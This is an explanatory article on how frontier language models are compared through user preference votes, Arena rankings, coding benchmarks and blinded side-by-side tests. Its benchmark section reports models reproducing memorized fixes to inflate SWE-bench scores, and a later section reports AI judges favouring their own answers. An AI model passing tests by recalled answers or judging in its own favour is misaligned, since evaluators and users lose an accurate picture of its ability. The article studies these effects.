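# Comparing frontier language models on real user tasks: what preference tests and benchmarks measure

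## What it means to say that users prefer one model

In a preference test, a person sees two models' responses to the same request and says which is better. Researchers and companies collect these judgments, sometimes by the million, and use them to rank frontier models, the most capable models available at a given time. An older kind of ranking uses benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that testers run the same way on every model. The two kinds of ranking do not always agree, and people who use the models every day often disagree with both.

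A writer for Tom's Guide, a consumer technology site, gave two models the same prompt, which asked them to explain an idea to people with no technical background, using cooking as the setting. The writer read the answers side by side and described them in terms such as "highly intuitive", "detailed, methodical" and "familiar and accessible". Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026), in *From Feelings to Metrics*, use the case to illustrate vibe-testing, an informal practice in which people try their own prompts on a model and judge the answers by their own criteria. They point out that another person could run the same prompt with much the same criteria, weigh them differently and pick the other answer, even if both answers are correct.

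The writer's verdict is evidence about one reader, one prompt and one sitting. Reading the two explanations side by side does not show whether someone with no technical background would have learned more from the preferred one.

### Four meanings of "better"

The claim that users prefer one model can mean several things. In an invented example, the treasurer of a small housing association has to tell forty households about a new service charge. Each household's share depends on its floor area, so she needs a letter and a table of forty amounts. She can use any of four models, A to D.

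Model A has the highest score of the four models on a well-known mathematics benchmark. A tester measured that score before the user typed anything, using problems the user did not write.

She gives all four models the same request and reads the drafts. She likes B's best because the letter is friendly, the table is tidy, and the draft looks ready to send. A researcher who asked which she preferred at that moment would have recorded B.

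She sends B's letter. Two days later a neighbour complains, and she discovers that B took three floor areas from an out-of-date column of her spreadsheet. Fixing the mistake takes her an evening. C's plainer draft had every sum correct and needed one small edit, so she would have finished in ten minutes. A's sums were correct too, but its letter read like a legal notice and she would have had to rewrite it. C was the best of the four, judged by the result after the work is done.

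Three months later, she uses D for nearly everything. It is good enough, and it is built into the email program the association already pays for.

A different model came first on each of the four measures: the benchmark score, the response the user chose on sight, the result of the work, and the model she keeps using. None of these results is a measurement mistake. A model that fails at most things will lose on all four, but the rankings differ when the models are all fairly good, as they usually are when someone is choosing among frontier models.

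Most people want to know which model is most useful, meaning how far it helps a person achieve what they wanted, taking into account the time, effort and money they spend. The result of the work comes closest to measuring this, but it is the hardest to observe, because the treasurer sends one letter and never learns what would have happened with the other three. Continued use is easy to count, but it reflects price, habit and the employer's choice of software as well as quality. A benchmark score is repeatable and the same for everybody, although it covers only tasks that come with a scoring rule. The choice on sight takes about a minute and works for any request, including one for a friendly letter, which has no answer key.

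### The terms of a comparison

A pairwise comparison is a judgment of which of two responses to the same request is better. *Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) gives the usual reason for using them. Requests to a chat assistant are often open-ended, and it is very hard to write a program that grades the answers, so testers typically ask people to compare two answers at a time.

Blinding means hiding from the judge which model produced which response. Without it, the judge might favour the model she already pays for, or mark down one she has read bad things about.

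The simplest summary of the results is the win rate, the share of comparisons that a model wins. Many tests let the judge declare a tie, and the win rate then depends on how the analyst counts ties. Suppose a model wins 45 comparisons out of 100, loses 35 and ties 20. Its win rate is 45% if ties count as comparisons but not as wins, 55% if each tie counts as half a win, and about 56% (45 out of 80) if ties are excluded. All three conventions are reasonable, but a reader who does not know which one the analyst used cannot tell whether the model usually wins. Zheng and colleagues exclude ties from their win rates. Itzhak and colleagues report the share of ties next to each win rate.

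An AI judge can score or compare responses in a person's place. The judge is either a language model or a model that has learned from human votes. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes AI judges as a scalable way to approximate human preferences that would otherwise be very expensive to collect. Itzhak and colleagues had AI judges compare programming answers from the point of view of four made-up users, including a beginner student and an advanced developer.

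Users can compare agents as well as single answers. An agent is a language model that works through many steps with tools such as a browser or a command line. The treasurer could have told an agent to open the spreadsheet, work out the charges, write the letters and send them. The software that gives the model its tools, instructions and memory is called the harness. The same model can do well in one harness and badly in another, so a comparison of two agents always compares the models together with their harnesses.

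### Arena

The best-known source of pairwise comparisons is Arena, a free public website. Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* (2026) explains that a visitor enters a prompt, receives answers from two anonymous models, and votes for the one they prefer. Visitors can ask the same two models follow-up questions before voting. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, then draws new models for the next prompt. Visitors can also compare two models they pick by name, or chat with just one, but according to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast while the models are anonymous count towards the official rankings.

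The site began in spring 2023 as a project of the research group LMSYS, which *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) traces to a collaboration between the University of California, Berkeley, and four other universities. *LMArena* (Zhang, 2025) credits the launch to two Berkeley doctoral students, Anastasios Angelopoulos and Wei-Lin Chiang, who worked closely with the Berkeley professor Ion Stoica. The first ranking covered nine models and used about 4,700 votes from a single week. Vicuna, a model made by LMSYS, ranked first. A year later the site was already one of the field's standard references, and *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reported more than 240,000 votes. The project became a company in 2025. The site changed its name from Chatbot Arena to LMArena, and then to Arena in January 2026.

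By June 2026 the numbers were much larger. In *$100M in eight months*, Angelopoulos reported more than 82 million votes, 700 million conversations and 10 million monthly visitors, or roughly one vote for every eight or nine conversations. The votes therefore cover only a small part of what people do on the site. The ratio does not show how often people skip the vote, because some of the conversations took place in the mode without voting.

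Arena uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method for paired comparisons, to turn the votes into a score for each language model. *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary of the rankings by the Chinese technology site IT之家, gives the standings for 16 to 22 November 2026. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the overall list with 1527 points. Anthropic's newly released Claude Fable 5.2 entered in seventh place with 1503, the same score as the company's older Claude Opus 4.6. Two points separated seventh place from tenth. According to the summary, the list reflects users' subjective preferences and is not an absolute test of ability, and differences within the margin of error count as ties.

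A vote for one answer over another also doesn't record how good the preferred answer was, though Arena has given voters a crude way to indicate this. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied votes from May 2023 to August 2024, when voters could choose "A is better", "B is better", "tie" or "both are bad". In the paper's model, *q*ₐ and *q*ᵦ are the quality of the two answers as the voter perceives it, and *r* is the lowest quality the voter will accept. If both *q*ₐ and *q*ᵦ are below *r*, the voter presses "both are bad". Otherwise the voter picks the better answer or calls a tie. Choosing A over B requires only a comparison of the two answers, while rejecting both depends on the voter's standard, which can change.

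Users' standards seem to have risen a good deal. Chen and colleagues looked at 1.26 million blind votes on pairs of models whose versions never changed. In the fourteen pairs that voters judged often in both years, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% in 2023 to 23.3% in 2024, and it rose in every pair. Among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend over 2024. Chen and colleagues conclude that people became harder to please as AI in general improved. Their data contain no prompt text, so they could allow for harder prompts only through labels such as language, length and difficulty, but the rise also appears when they follow the same voter on the same pair of models. A preference ranking can therefore stay the same while voters grow less satisfied with all the models in it.

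### The stages of a comparison

The 2023 post that introduced the site classified evaluation methods by where the questions put to the models come from, who or what judges the answers, and which number is reported. If we add which models are tested and what question the judge has to answer, the scheme covers any comparison in this field, from a magazine review to a ranking built on millions of votes.

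Error, either chance or systematic, can enter at every stage. Chance error arises because any test uses a limited number of prompts and judges, and it shrinks as votes are added. Systematic error pushes the result in one direction however many votes there are. For example, if voters don't check the sums in a table, more votes will give a more precise estimate of which model makes the tidiest tables, not which makes the most accurate ones.

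1. Whose tasks are they? The prompts may come from academic datasets, from another language model, or from people with something they want done. Error enters when those tasks differ from the ones the reader of the ranking has in mind. Arena advises visitors to keep sensitive information out of their prompts, so a job like the treasurer's, with its list of named households, is probably rarer there than it is in offices.

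2. Which models, and with what settings? The entries on Arena's list carry labels such as "High" and "Max", which mark how much effort the model may put into reasoning before it answers. A person who uses the same model at a lower setting, or inside a product that adds its own instructions and search tools, is using something different from what the voters saw. Whoever runs the test also decides which models take part and which ones meet.

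3. What does the judge see? A judge may see two finished texts, or a working web page, or the whole record of an agent's session. Features that are visible but beside the point can sway the verdict, and faults that do not show on the page cannot count against a model. The treasurer had no way of seeing the out-of-date column just by reading B's draft.

4. What question does the judge answer? Arena's help page asks which response the visitor prefers, while Arena's *How It Works* tells visitors to decide which answer "best fits your needs". Those are close, but a visitor could like one answer and need the other. Itzhak and colleagues fixed an order of priority for their programming tasks: if only one of two answers passes the correctness tests, it wins outright, and clarity, tone and the rest matter only when the tests cannot separate the two. When nobody fixes such an order, each voter supplies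 their own, and the same button can mean different things.

5. How does the analyst combine the answers? Somebody has to decide what a tie is worth, how much weight each kind of prompt gets, and whether to report one ranking for everybody or several for different groups. Chance error shows up here as a margin around each score. So does a loss that no margin reveals: if half the voters strongly prefer one model and half strongly prefer the other, the average puts the two level, and hardly any of those voters would agree that they are.

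## Why benchmark scores do not settle which model a user will find useful

Benchmark makers set all five of these stages before any user is involved, so the scores measure how models perform on tasks and under conditions that the makers chose.

Itzhak and colleagues surveyed 51 volunteers recruited through social media, and 86% said they had at some point used a model that felt significantly different from what its benchmark scores suggested. Asked what benchmarks fail to measure, respondents most often chose fit with their own workflow and style. The sample was small and unusual, because 94% were AI specialists or other technical people and 92% used AI tools daily. The 86% figure also doesn't show how often this happens, because the question was whether it had ever happened. Respondents still cared about right answers. When they tried models out for themselves, as 82% had done, 92% looked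 at correctness, 59% at clarity and 41% at workflow fit.

The same researchers collected 40 public comparisons of models from YouTube, Reddit, blogs and news sites. They used language models to find the passages in which a reviewer tried something and judged the result, then checked those passages by hand. They identified seven things that people vary when they test a model, such as how vague the request is and whether they supply reference material. They also identified eleven things that people look at in the result, including how much mental effort an answer demands and how consistent the results are across repeated runs. Because the researchers chose only reports that contained subjective judgments, the collection can't show how common such judgments are. It is more useful as a list of what a benchmark would have to cover. A typical coding benchmark covers little on that list besides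 correctness.

### Other people's tasks, stated too clearly

Benchmark tasks tend to be much more explicit than real requests. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), a post by the company behind the coding agent Devin, reproduces a task from the benchmark Terminal-Bench 4.0. The task asks for a faster replacement for part of NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks. It lists the features to leave out, explains how to handle awkward inputs, and describes the hidden checks, including the requirement that the new code run at least 5,000 times faster.

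Few people write to an assistant like that. The treasurer would probably type something like "can you do the service charge letter", and the model would have to work out that the sums matter more than the tone. Programmers also leave requirements unstated. Cognition's examples are that new code should reuse what the project already has, follow its conventions, and come with tests that catch real bugs. A model can be excellent at following a full specification and still be poor at inferring what a short request leaves out.

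Itzhak and colleagues tested what happens when the request and the judging both change to suit the user. They took 100 short Python problems from each of two benchmarks. For each of four made-up users, a language model wrote a profile of what that person would ask for and value, then rewrote the problems to match. AI judges compared two models' answers, with the correctness tests still taking priority. As a control, the researchers also had the problems reworded without any information about the user.

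The table gives GPT-5.1's win rate against GPT-OSS-20B on one of the two benchmarks. GPT-5.1 is a commercial OpenAI model from 2025, and GPT-OSS-20B is a much smaller model that OpenAI released for anyone to download. Ties made up at most 3% of the comparisons, so counting them differently would barely change the win rates.

| Prompts | Beginner | Intermediate | Researcher | Advanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
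| Original | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.91 |
| Reworded only | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.93 |
| Personalised | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.58 |

All four users share the original prompts, so the differences along the top row come from the judging criteria. GPT-5.1 tended to answer a bare problem with a short solution, while GPT-OSS-20B wrote like a tutor, which the "beginner" judges preferred. Once the prompt made clear that a beginner was asking, GPT-5.1 adapted and won 77% of the comparisons. Personalising the prompts did not always help the larger model, whose win rate with the advanced developer fell from 91% to 58%. In a comparison between two sizes of the Qwen3 model, personalisation did not change the beginner's preference.

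These numbers come from AI judges, and two of the three judges for this pair were the models being compared. Six graduate students also judged 32 comparisons, none of which involved this pair. They agreed with the AI judges 89% of the time on the 24 comparisons with original prompts. They agreed less often on the eight with personalised prompts, a result Itzhak and colleagues call inconclusive. The students' check therefore lends some support to the kind of judgment behind the 0.03, but very little to the kind behind the 0.77. The experiment makes a good case that a benchmark problem without personal context can hide how a model responds to a particular person, but whether real beginners' preferences would change this much is an open question.

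### What changes when a person does the asking

A benchmark gives a model a complete question and takes one reply, whereas a person with the same question words it in their own way, may ask again after reading the reply, and then decides what to believe. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) measured how much this changes the result. It tested two models from 2024, GPT-4o and the much weaker Llama-3.1-8b, on 396 multiple-choice questions about mathematics, physics and moral reasoning from MMLU, a widely used benchmark. Each model answered every question 50 times on its own. In the main study, 650 online workers each answered three questions alone and nine with the help of one of the models. They had to send the model at least one message but could otherwise use it as they liked. They earned ten cents for each correct answer.

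GPT-4o beat Llama by an average of 25 percentage points when the models answered alone in free text. When people used the models to answer the questions, GPT-4o's lead shrank to 9 points if they went straight to the chatbot and to 5 points if they tried the question themselves first.

Benchmark scores differ from results in use partly because of the answer format. Many published MMLU scores come from making the model reply with a single letter, and these scores differed from the accuracy of people working with the model by an average of 21 percentage points. Letting the model answer freely cut the difference to 10 points. The remaining difference has more to do with how people ask. Only 34% of the conversations followed the benchmark's pattern, in which the person enters the question almost word for word and submits the model's answer.

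Chang and colleagues examined more than 300 conversations in which people using GPT-4o got a question wrong, even though the model alone had answered it correctly all 50 times. GPT-4o gave the right answer in only 36% of these conversations. In the others it gave a wrong answer or no clear one, often because the person had asked a related but vaguer question, such as a maths problem with a vital detail missing. People also corrected the models' mistakes, more often with Llama, which made more of them, and these corrections recovered some of the points Llama would have lost.

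A single-turn test would also miss cases where a model reached the right answer only later in a conversation. Among the questions that a model alone almost always got wrong but a person using it got right, the model moved from a wrong or unclear answer to the right one during the conversation about 10% of the time.

The stronger model stayed ahead, but by a smaller margin than on the benchmark. This matters to anyone deciding whether a better model is worth its higher price. However, the workers were answering four-option multiple-choice questions that someone else had set, and both models are now old. Newer models may be better at noticing that a number is missing and asking for it, which would bring a user's results closer to the benchmark score.

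### Training on the test

A test also loses its value when a model has already seen the answers. SWE-bench Verified, a standard measure of coding ability for a year and a half, contains 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a description of a problem and the code from before the fix, and writes a change. Hidden tests check that the change solves the problem and breaks nothing else. OpenAI created this version in August 2024 by having engineers remove bad problems from an older set. In February 2026 the company stopped reporting scores on it, and explained why in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

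OpenAI re-examined 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, which its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some tests require details that the task never mentions. In one problem, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct solution that gives the function another name fails. Other tests check for extra features that the description leaves out. A model that failed all of the roughly 82 faulty problems and solved all the others would score about 84%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%.

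A model can still pass a faulty problem if it has memorized the original fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task did not explicitly ask for. In its reasoning, the model wrote that Django had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the problems. All three could reproduce the original fix or specific wording for some of them. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a task's ID number. Memorization raises the score without helping a user whose code is private or whose bug nobody has fixed yet.

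Developers can also train a model for a test without showing it the answers, by having it practise on many similar problems. Cognition observes that models have become very good at following long, careful specifications, the kind most coding benchmarks contain. The company offers no evidence that practising for benchmarks caused this, and the skill also helps users. Still, higher scores on these benchmarks may overstate how much a model has improved for someone who types one hurried line.

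OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, a set of longer tasks, as a replacement for the benchmark. The best models' pass rate on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited that set too, and in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* it estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and withdraws its recommendation. Some of the faulty tests reject good solutions, while others check so little that half-finished ones pass, so it is unclear whether a given score is too high or too low.

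### Scores that bunch near the top

Even a sound test stops distinguishing between models once they all do well on it, partly because the small differences left between their scores may be due to chance. If the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified are treated as a random sample of such problems, a score of 80% has a 95% margin of error of about 3.5 points either way. Comparing two models on the same problems is usually somewhat more precise, but a lead of one or two points on a set of that size is still weak evidence that one model is better.

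A nearly saturated test can also hide large differences between models. In a table in Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026), six of the seven models scored between 88.3% and 92.8% on Terminal-Bench 2.1. Cognition's own SWE-2 came first, 2.9 points ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On the newer Terminal-Bench 4, the same six ranged from 20.3% to 57.9%, and SWE-2 scored 27.3%, less than half of GPT-6 Astra's 57.9%.

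Whether the harder test is the better guide depends on the user's work. For a person whose work resembles the older tasks, those models are close to interchangeable, and price or speed should probably decide. A person with harder work would be misled by the older scores, and readers cannot tell from a score alone which case applies to them.

### From passing tests to a change worth keeping

In software, a good measure of usefulness is whether a project's maintainers, the people in charge of it, would merge a proposed change, meaning accept it into the main code. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, describes an experiment in which four maintainers of projects in the SWE-bench Verified benchmark reviewed 296 changes from five models. METR did not tell them whether a person or an AI had written each change. Most of the changes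 had already passed the benchmark's tests.

Maintainers can be inconsistent, so METR also showed them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and they accepted 68%. METR adjusted the AI results by counting a 68% acceptance rate as 100%, and still found that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests. Acceptance was on average 24 percentage points below the benchmark score. Some rejected changes were untidy or ignored the project's standards, while others broke other code or did not properly fix the problem.

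The comparison between models matters more here than the overall drop, because a test that overstated every model's performance equally would still rank them correctly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests on 51 problems and the newer Claude 4 Opus on 60, yet the share of changes that maintainers would merge hardly rose. GPT-5 passed on 61, but METR found its code quality substantially weaker than that of the Anthropic models.

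The models had one attempt each and no feedback, whereas a human contributor would read the maintainer's comments and try again. METR therefore does not claim that the models were incapable of acceptable work. One more message might have been enough to fix many of the untidy changes. Like ChatBench, the experiment partly measures how much is missed when a test stops after one turn. The newest model it tested dates from September 2025.

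Cognition has tried to build the maintainer's standard into a benchmark. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) presented the first version in June 2026 as a test of whether a maintainer would merge the change. Version 2.0 followed in October. More than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks from projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. They also wrote the grading criteria. Some criteria are blocking, so a solution that fails one scores zero. The remaining points come from a weighted list of requirements.

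The prompts are deliberately incomplete, and some criteria reward what Cognition calls thoroughness. For example, a prompt may point to a bug in one part of the code when a neighbouring part has the same bug, and a thorough solution fixes both. The developers also did not automatically treat a project's past fix as the right answer, and in 80% of the tasks the reference solution differs from it.

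The stricter standard widened the gap between the best and worst of the eight models that Cognition lists, from 10.7 points on version 1.1 to 27.8 points on version 2.0. Claude Opus 5.5 led on both versions, scoring 54.6% and then 45.5%. Cognition's own SWE-2 dropped from third place to sixth.

Version 2.0 comes closer to measuring real use than hidden tests do, because its criteria cover things that maintainers care about and tests cannot easily check. But it still represents only one kind of user. Someone writing a throwaway script to rename photos doesn't need a model that spends extra time on project conventions, and a maintainer's requirements do not help someone choose a model for writing letters. Cognition, which runs the benchmark, also sells a coding agent and trains models that compete on it, although SWE-2's fall in the rankings suggests that the company did not tune version 2.0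 to its own advantage.

### The same model under other conditions

Cognition reports each model's score at the reasoning effort where it scored highest, but many people never change that setting. In March 2026, Anthropic lowered the default effort in Claude Code, its coding agent, from high to medium because some users waited so long that the program seemed frozen. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, internal tests had shown only slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits on most tasks. Users soon complained that the product felt less intelligent, but most stayed on medium even after Anthropic made the setting easier to see. Benchmark scores at high effort therefore did not measure the product as most of them used it. Anthropic reversed the change in April.

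Two scores reported under the same benchmark name can also come from different harnesses. The research group Epoch AI runs 484 of the 500 problems, and it significantly upgraded its harness in February 2026, according to its *SWE-bench Verified* page. Its older and newer scores therefore come from different set-ups, and neither necessarily matches the tool in which a programmer uses the model.

Faults in the service are harder still to detect with a benchmark. In August and early September 2025, Claude users began to report worse or inconsistent answers, though the model names on the menu had not changed. Anthropic's postmortem, published on 17 September and summarised in InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), traced the problem to three overlapping bugs. One sent requests to the wrong servers and, in its worst hour, on 31 August, affected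 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Another, a misconfiguration, corrupted some output from three models in late August and continued into September for one of them. The third, a compiler bug, affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

Anthropic's own evaluations did not detect the decline, partly because Claude "often recovers well from isolated mistakes", according to the company's postmortem, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025). A model that makes a mistake and then corrects it would get full marks on a test that checks only the final answer, but a person watching would have seen the mistake and lost time over it. Privacy rules also limited which conversations Anthropic's engineers could read, so they struggled to find the examples behind the complaints.

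Two more changes to Claude Code made it worse in spring 2026, after the lower effort setting. One was meant to clear old reasoning from the model's working history once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour away. A bug cleared it again at every later turn, so the model kept losing the reasoning behind its earlier steps. A test that runs a task from start to finish without a long break would never trigger this bug. The other change was an instruction to keep final answers to 100 words or fewer unless the task needed more. It made the coding worse, though weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. Anthropic says that neither its evaluations nor its staff's own use reproduced the problems at first, and that users' reports made the fixes possible.

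Users in both episodes were right that something had changed, but not every complaint is reliable. Anthropic found the early reports hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback, and Chen and colleagues' voters became more dissatisfied with models that had not changed. People can also notice that a model has become worse without knowing why.

### What benchmarks do better

Anthropic needed a benchmark to find the harmful line in Claude Code's instructions. Once the company knew something was wrong, its engineers removed lines one at a time and ran a wider set of evaluations after each removal. One evaluation showed that the limit on length caused a 3% drop, and the company withdrew that line. Asking users to vote on every version of the instructions would have been slow, and detecting a 3% difference would have taken a great many votes.

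Benchmarks are also easy to repeat. Chang and colleagues needed 650 people to compare two models, and would need new volunteers to test a third. With a fixed set of problems and an automatic grader, a tester can run a new model through the same tasks on the day it comes out. Most of the work is in writing good problems beforehand, which took 40 hours per task for FrontierCode.

Above all, a benchmark can check whether an answer is correct. A short program comparing the treasurer's forty amounts with the right ones would have caught the errors in B's draft. When METR's reviewers rejected code that had passed the tests, they were applying expert judgment after those tests had screened out many failures. A casual reader who votes on a first impression often has no such check.

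Other people can inspect a benchmark's mistakes. Because the problem, the test and the original fix were all available, OpenAI could show that a particular test rejected good solutions. A preference vote leaves much less to examine, since the voter rarely records a reason.

People can get some of these advantages for their own work by testing each new model on a set of past tasks whose right answers they know. In Itzhak and colleagues' survey, 83% wanted tools that would make their informal testing more structured or automatic. The tasks in such a set are familiar, but chance still affects the score. With twenty tasks, a score of 80% has a margin of error of roughly 18 points either way, so the test can identify a clearly unsuitable model but cannot separate two good ones.

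## How a blinded side-by-side comparison is run

A service-charge letter has no answer key, so someone has to read the drafts and judge them. Factors unrelated to the drafts' quality, such as which one came first or which company's model wrote it, can influence that judgment. A blinded side-by-side comparison aims to remove as many of these influences as possible, and each step guards against a particular error.

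### Preparing the answers

The organiser starts by collecting tasks, preferably before seeing how either model handles them, because someone who chooses tasks afterwards will tend to remember the prompts on which their favourite model did well. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), the technical report on a reasoning model of that name, describes a set of 1,276 tasks in English. Experts wrote some to a plan that covered many kinds of use, and the others came from the logs of Copilot, Microsoft's consumer chatbot. Microsoft dropped logged prompts that contained personal information, lacked context, or needed images, outside tools or a coding environment. These exclusions are sensible, but they would have removed the treasurer's task.

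The organiser then chooses which models to compare, ideally at random. If people pick the models themselves, they may take their hardest problems to the model they trust most, which will then look worse than it is. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a ranking that the company builds from votes in a chat application. GPT-4.1 was by far the most popular model there, so Scale draws pairs by a rule that favours pairs with few votes so far. The rule selects only the second model in each pair, because the first is always the one the user is already talking to.

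Both models must receive the same input, or one may win because it had better information. This is harder in the middle of a conversation, because one of the two models may have written the earlier replies. Scale adds a term to its statistical model to capture any advantage or disadvantage of being the model already in use.

The settings and the system prompt, meaning the standing instructions a model receives before the user's request, should also be chosen in advance. Otherwise a difference in instructions can be mistaken for a difference between models. Giving every model identical instructions does not always solve the problem. *Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared code completions, which often have to fill a gap in the middle of a file. Many chat models were bad at this because they had learned to write from beginning to end. With one standard prompt, Llama 3.1 70B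 passed only 7.4% of a set of gap-filling problems. The researchers then told the models to repeat a little of the surrounding code, which their software trimmed off, and Llama's pass rate rose to 49%. Most of the earlier failures had been formatting errors or duplicated code, so without the change the votes would largely have measured how well each model handled an awkward format.

Prompts also affect results when models produce finished documents. In *GDPval*, OpenAI's comparison of work by AI models and by professionals, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) prompted GPT-5 to check its files carefully before submitting them, and its win rate rose by 5 percentage points. An organiser who tunes the prompt for one model and leaves the other with a default could create a lead of that size.

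### What the judge sees

An answer's position can affect users' choices more than its content. Copilot Arena shows two completions, one above the other, inside a programmer's editor. Pressing Tab accepts the top one and Shift+Tab the bottom one. Users accepted the top one 86% of the time. A model that always appeared on top would have won easily almost regardless of what it wrote, so the software randomizes the order.

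Random order stops position from favouring either model, but it does not restore the information that position bias destroys. Suppose that 72% of choices go to the top completion regardless of content, and that the other 28% reflect a real comparison. If the real comparisons favour model A 70% of the time, A's overall win rate is

0.72 × 0.5 + 0.28 × 0.7 = 0.556.

The better model still comes out ahead, but with 56% of the votes instead of 70%. Copilot Arena is probably less extreme than this invented example. Chi and colleagues doubt that people pressed Tab by reflex, because the median user took six seconds to accept the top completion and nine to accept the bottom one. Some users may have read the top completion, found it good enough and accepted it without reading the other.

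The organiser hides the models' names so that people don't vote based on reputation. This means removing the names from the heading above each answer, and from any file names or answers that contain them.

Speed and display should also be the same for both answers. Copilot Arena shows nothing until both completions are ready. Showdown starts both answers together, but one can still arrive faster than the other, and Scale AI found that users tended to prefer the slower one. It guesses that people take a wait as a sign of careful thought, but acknowledges that some unmeasured difference between the answers could be the cause. Both answers should also appear in the same font and the same kind of window, with formatting codes rendered in both or in neither.

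### Asking, counting and revealing

Every rater should answer the same question, and the organiser should settle its wording before the first vote. In the MAI-Thinking-1 test, raters first marked each response as having no issues, minor issues or major issues in instruction following, factuality, conciseness and relevance, completeness, and style and tone. They used a search engine to help check facts. They then gave an overall preference on a seven-point scale from "much worse" to "much better". This order makes it harder for a rater to vote on a first impression.

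If users may decline to vote, they should decide before they see the answers, which is when Showdown lets them skip. Users who could skip after reading might do so whenever the choice was difficult, and the ranking would then be based on the easy cases.

A tie option lets raters say they have no preference instead of forcing them to guess. Showdown offers "both good" and "both bad" alongside the two answers, and counts a tie as half a win for each model. Copilot Arena has no tie option. A programmer who likes neither completion keeps typing, which doesn't affect the ranking, so a model isn't penalized for a useless completion when the other model's is equally useless. Over three months the system served more than 4.5 million suggestions and collected 11,604 votes, about one for every 390 suggestions. Programmers probably typed past many of the others without reading them, but some must have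 been bad.

Voters see the models' names only after they vote, so the names can't influence that vote. Later votes could still be less blind if regular voters learn to recognize each model's style. Showdown is not very exposed to this problem, because about 60% of its participants took part in three comparisons or fewer.

### How much does a name matter?

Few experiments have directly tested whether seeing the models' names changes which answers people prefer. The obvious design would show people answers from two rival models and tell only half of them which model wrote each answer. The closest example is an undated note from the company Pulse Labs, *When branding removed, GPT fans often prefer Bard responses*, which gives no figures to support the claim in its title. (Bard was Google's chatbot before Gemini.) There is better evidence on related questions.

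In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026), 162 online workers each used one of six GPT and Claude models. Each worker first saw a page with a model's name, release year and ability scores. The page was accurate for a third of the workers, described a stronger model than the one they would use for another third, and described a weaker one for the rest. The workers then used their assigned model to recreate an image, write a message to a potential employer and invent funny acronyms.

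Before using the model, people who expected a strong one rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, while those who expected a weak one rated it at 4.79. The gap narrowed after three tasks with the model but did not close. The quality of people's finished work depended on which model they actually used, and the description of the model had no clear effect on it. Whether the model met people's expectations predicted how their opinion of it changed, but the quality of their work did not.

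The experiment is good evidence for hiding names, with some qualifications. Participants saw a full sales pitch, which probably influences people more than a name alone would. Each participant rated only one model, while someone who sees two answers side by side has more information to judge them by. GPT-5 graded the work, and its scores agreed only weakly with those of human raters, who agreed just as weakly with one another. Morabito and colleagues conclude that the votes behind public leaderboards measure expectations at least as much as the models. That conclusion is too strong for Arena, because all its official votes are cast before the names appear. Morabito and colleagues also acknowledge that the benefit of blinding is an open question, because it works only when users cannot recognise a model from its output.

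Labels have changed readers' choices in studies comparing AI writing with human writing. In a field experiment by Parshakov, Naidenova and colleagues (2025), *Users Favor LLM-Generated Content -- Until They Know It's AI*, people generally preferred AI answers to human ones, but much less so when they knew the source. *The human-authorship halo* (2025) reports a similar test with literary passages. Readers chose the AI version 47.8% of the time when the labels were correct and 61.5% when the AI text carried a human author's name. But many readers have feelings about machines replacing writers, so there is no reason to expect the same 14-point shift when the labels are Claude and Gemini.

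*Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025) tested how model names affect AI judges. Claude favoured its own answers 47% of the time when the answers were unlabelled and 60% when they were labelled correctly. This is weak evidence about human judges, who aren't evaluating their own answers.

### What blinding cannot do

A judge may recognise which model wrote an answer even when its name is hidden. The professionals in GDPval compared files with the models' names removed, but Patwardhan and colleagues warn that the professionals may still have guessed the source. OpenAI's models used a lot of em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes called itself Grok. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) describes programs that learned to identify which model had written a text, and they did about as well after another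 model had paraphrased or translated it. A casual voter would do much worse than a trained program, and these results don't show how often people on a public site recognise a model. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight AI judges favoured their own answers to medical questions slightly more strongly without names than with them, which suggests they were responding to something in the text itself.

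An organiser can try to remove clues to which model wrote each response. *A Consensus-Based Framework for Relative Preference Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) proposes stripping out each model's typical formatting and style markers where possible. But judges then no longer compare what the user would receive. If one model's habit of laying out amounts in a table makes its responses easier to use, judges won't see that advantage once the table is removed.

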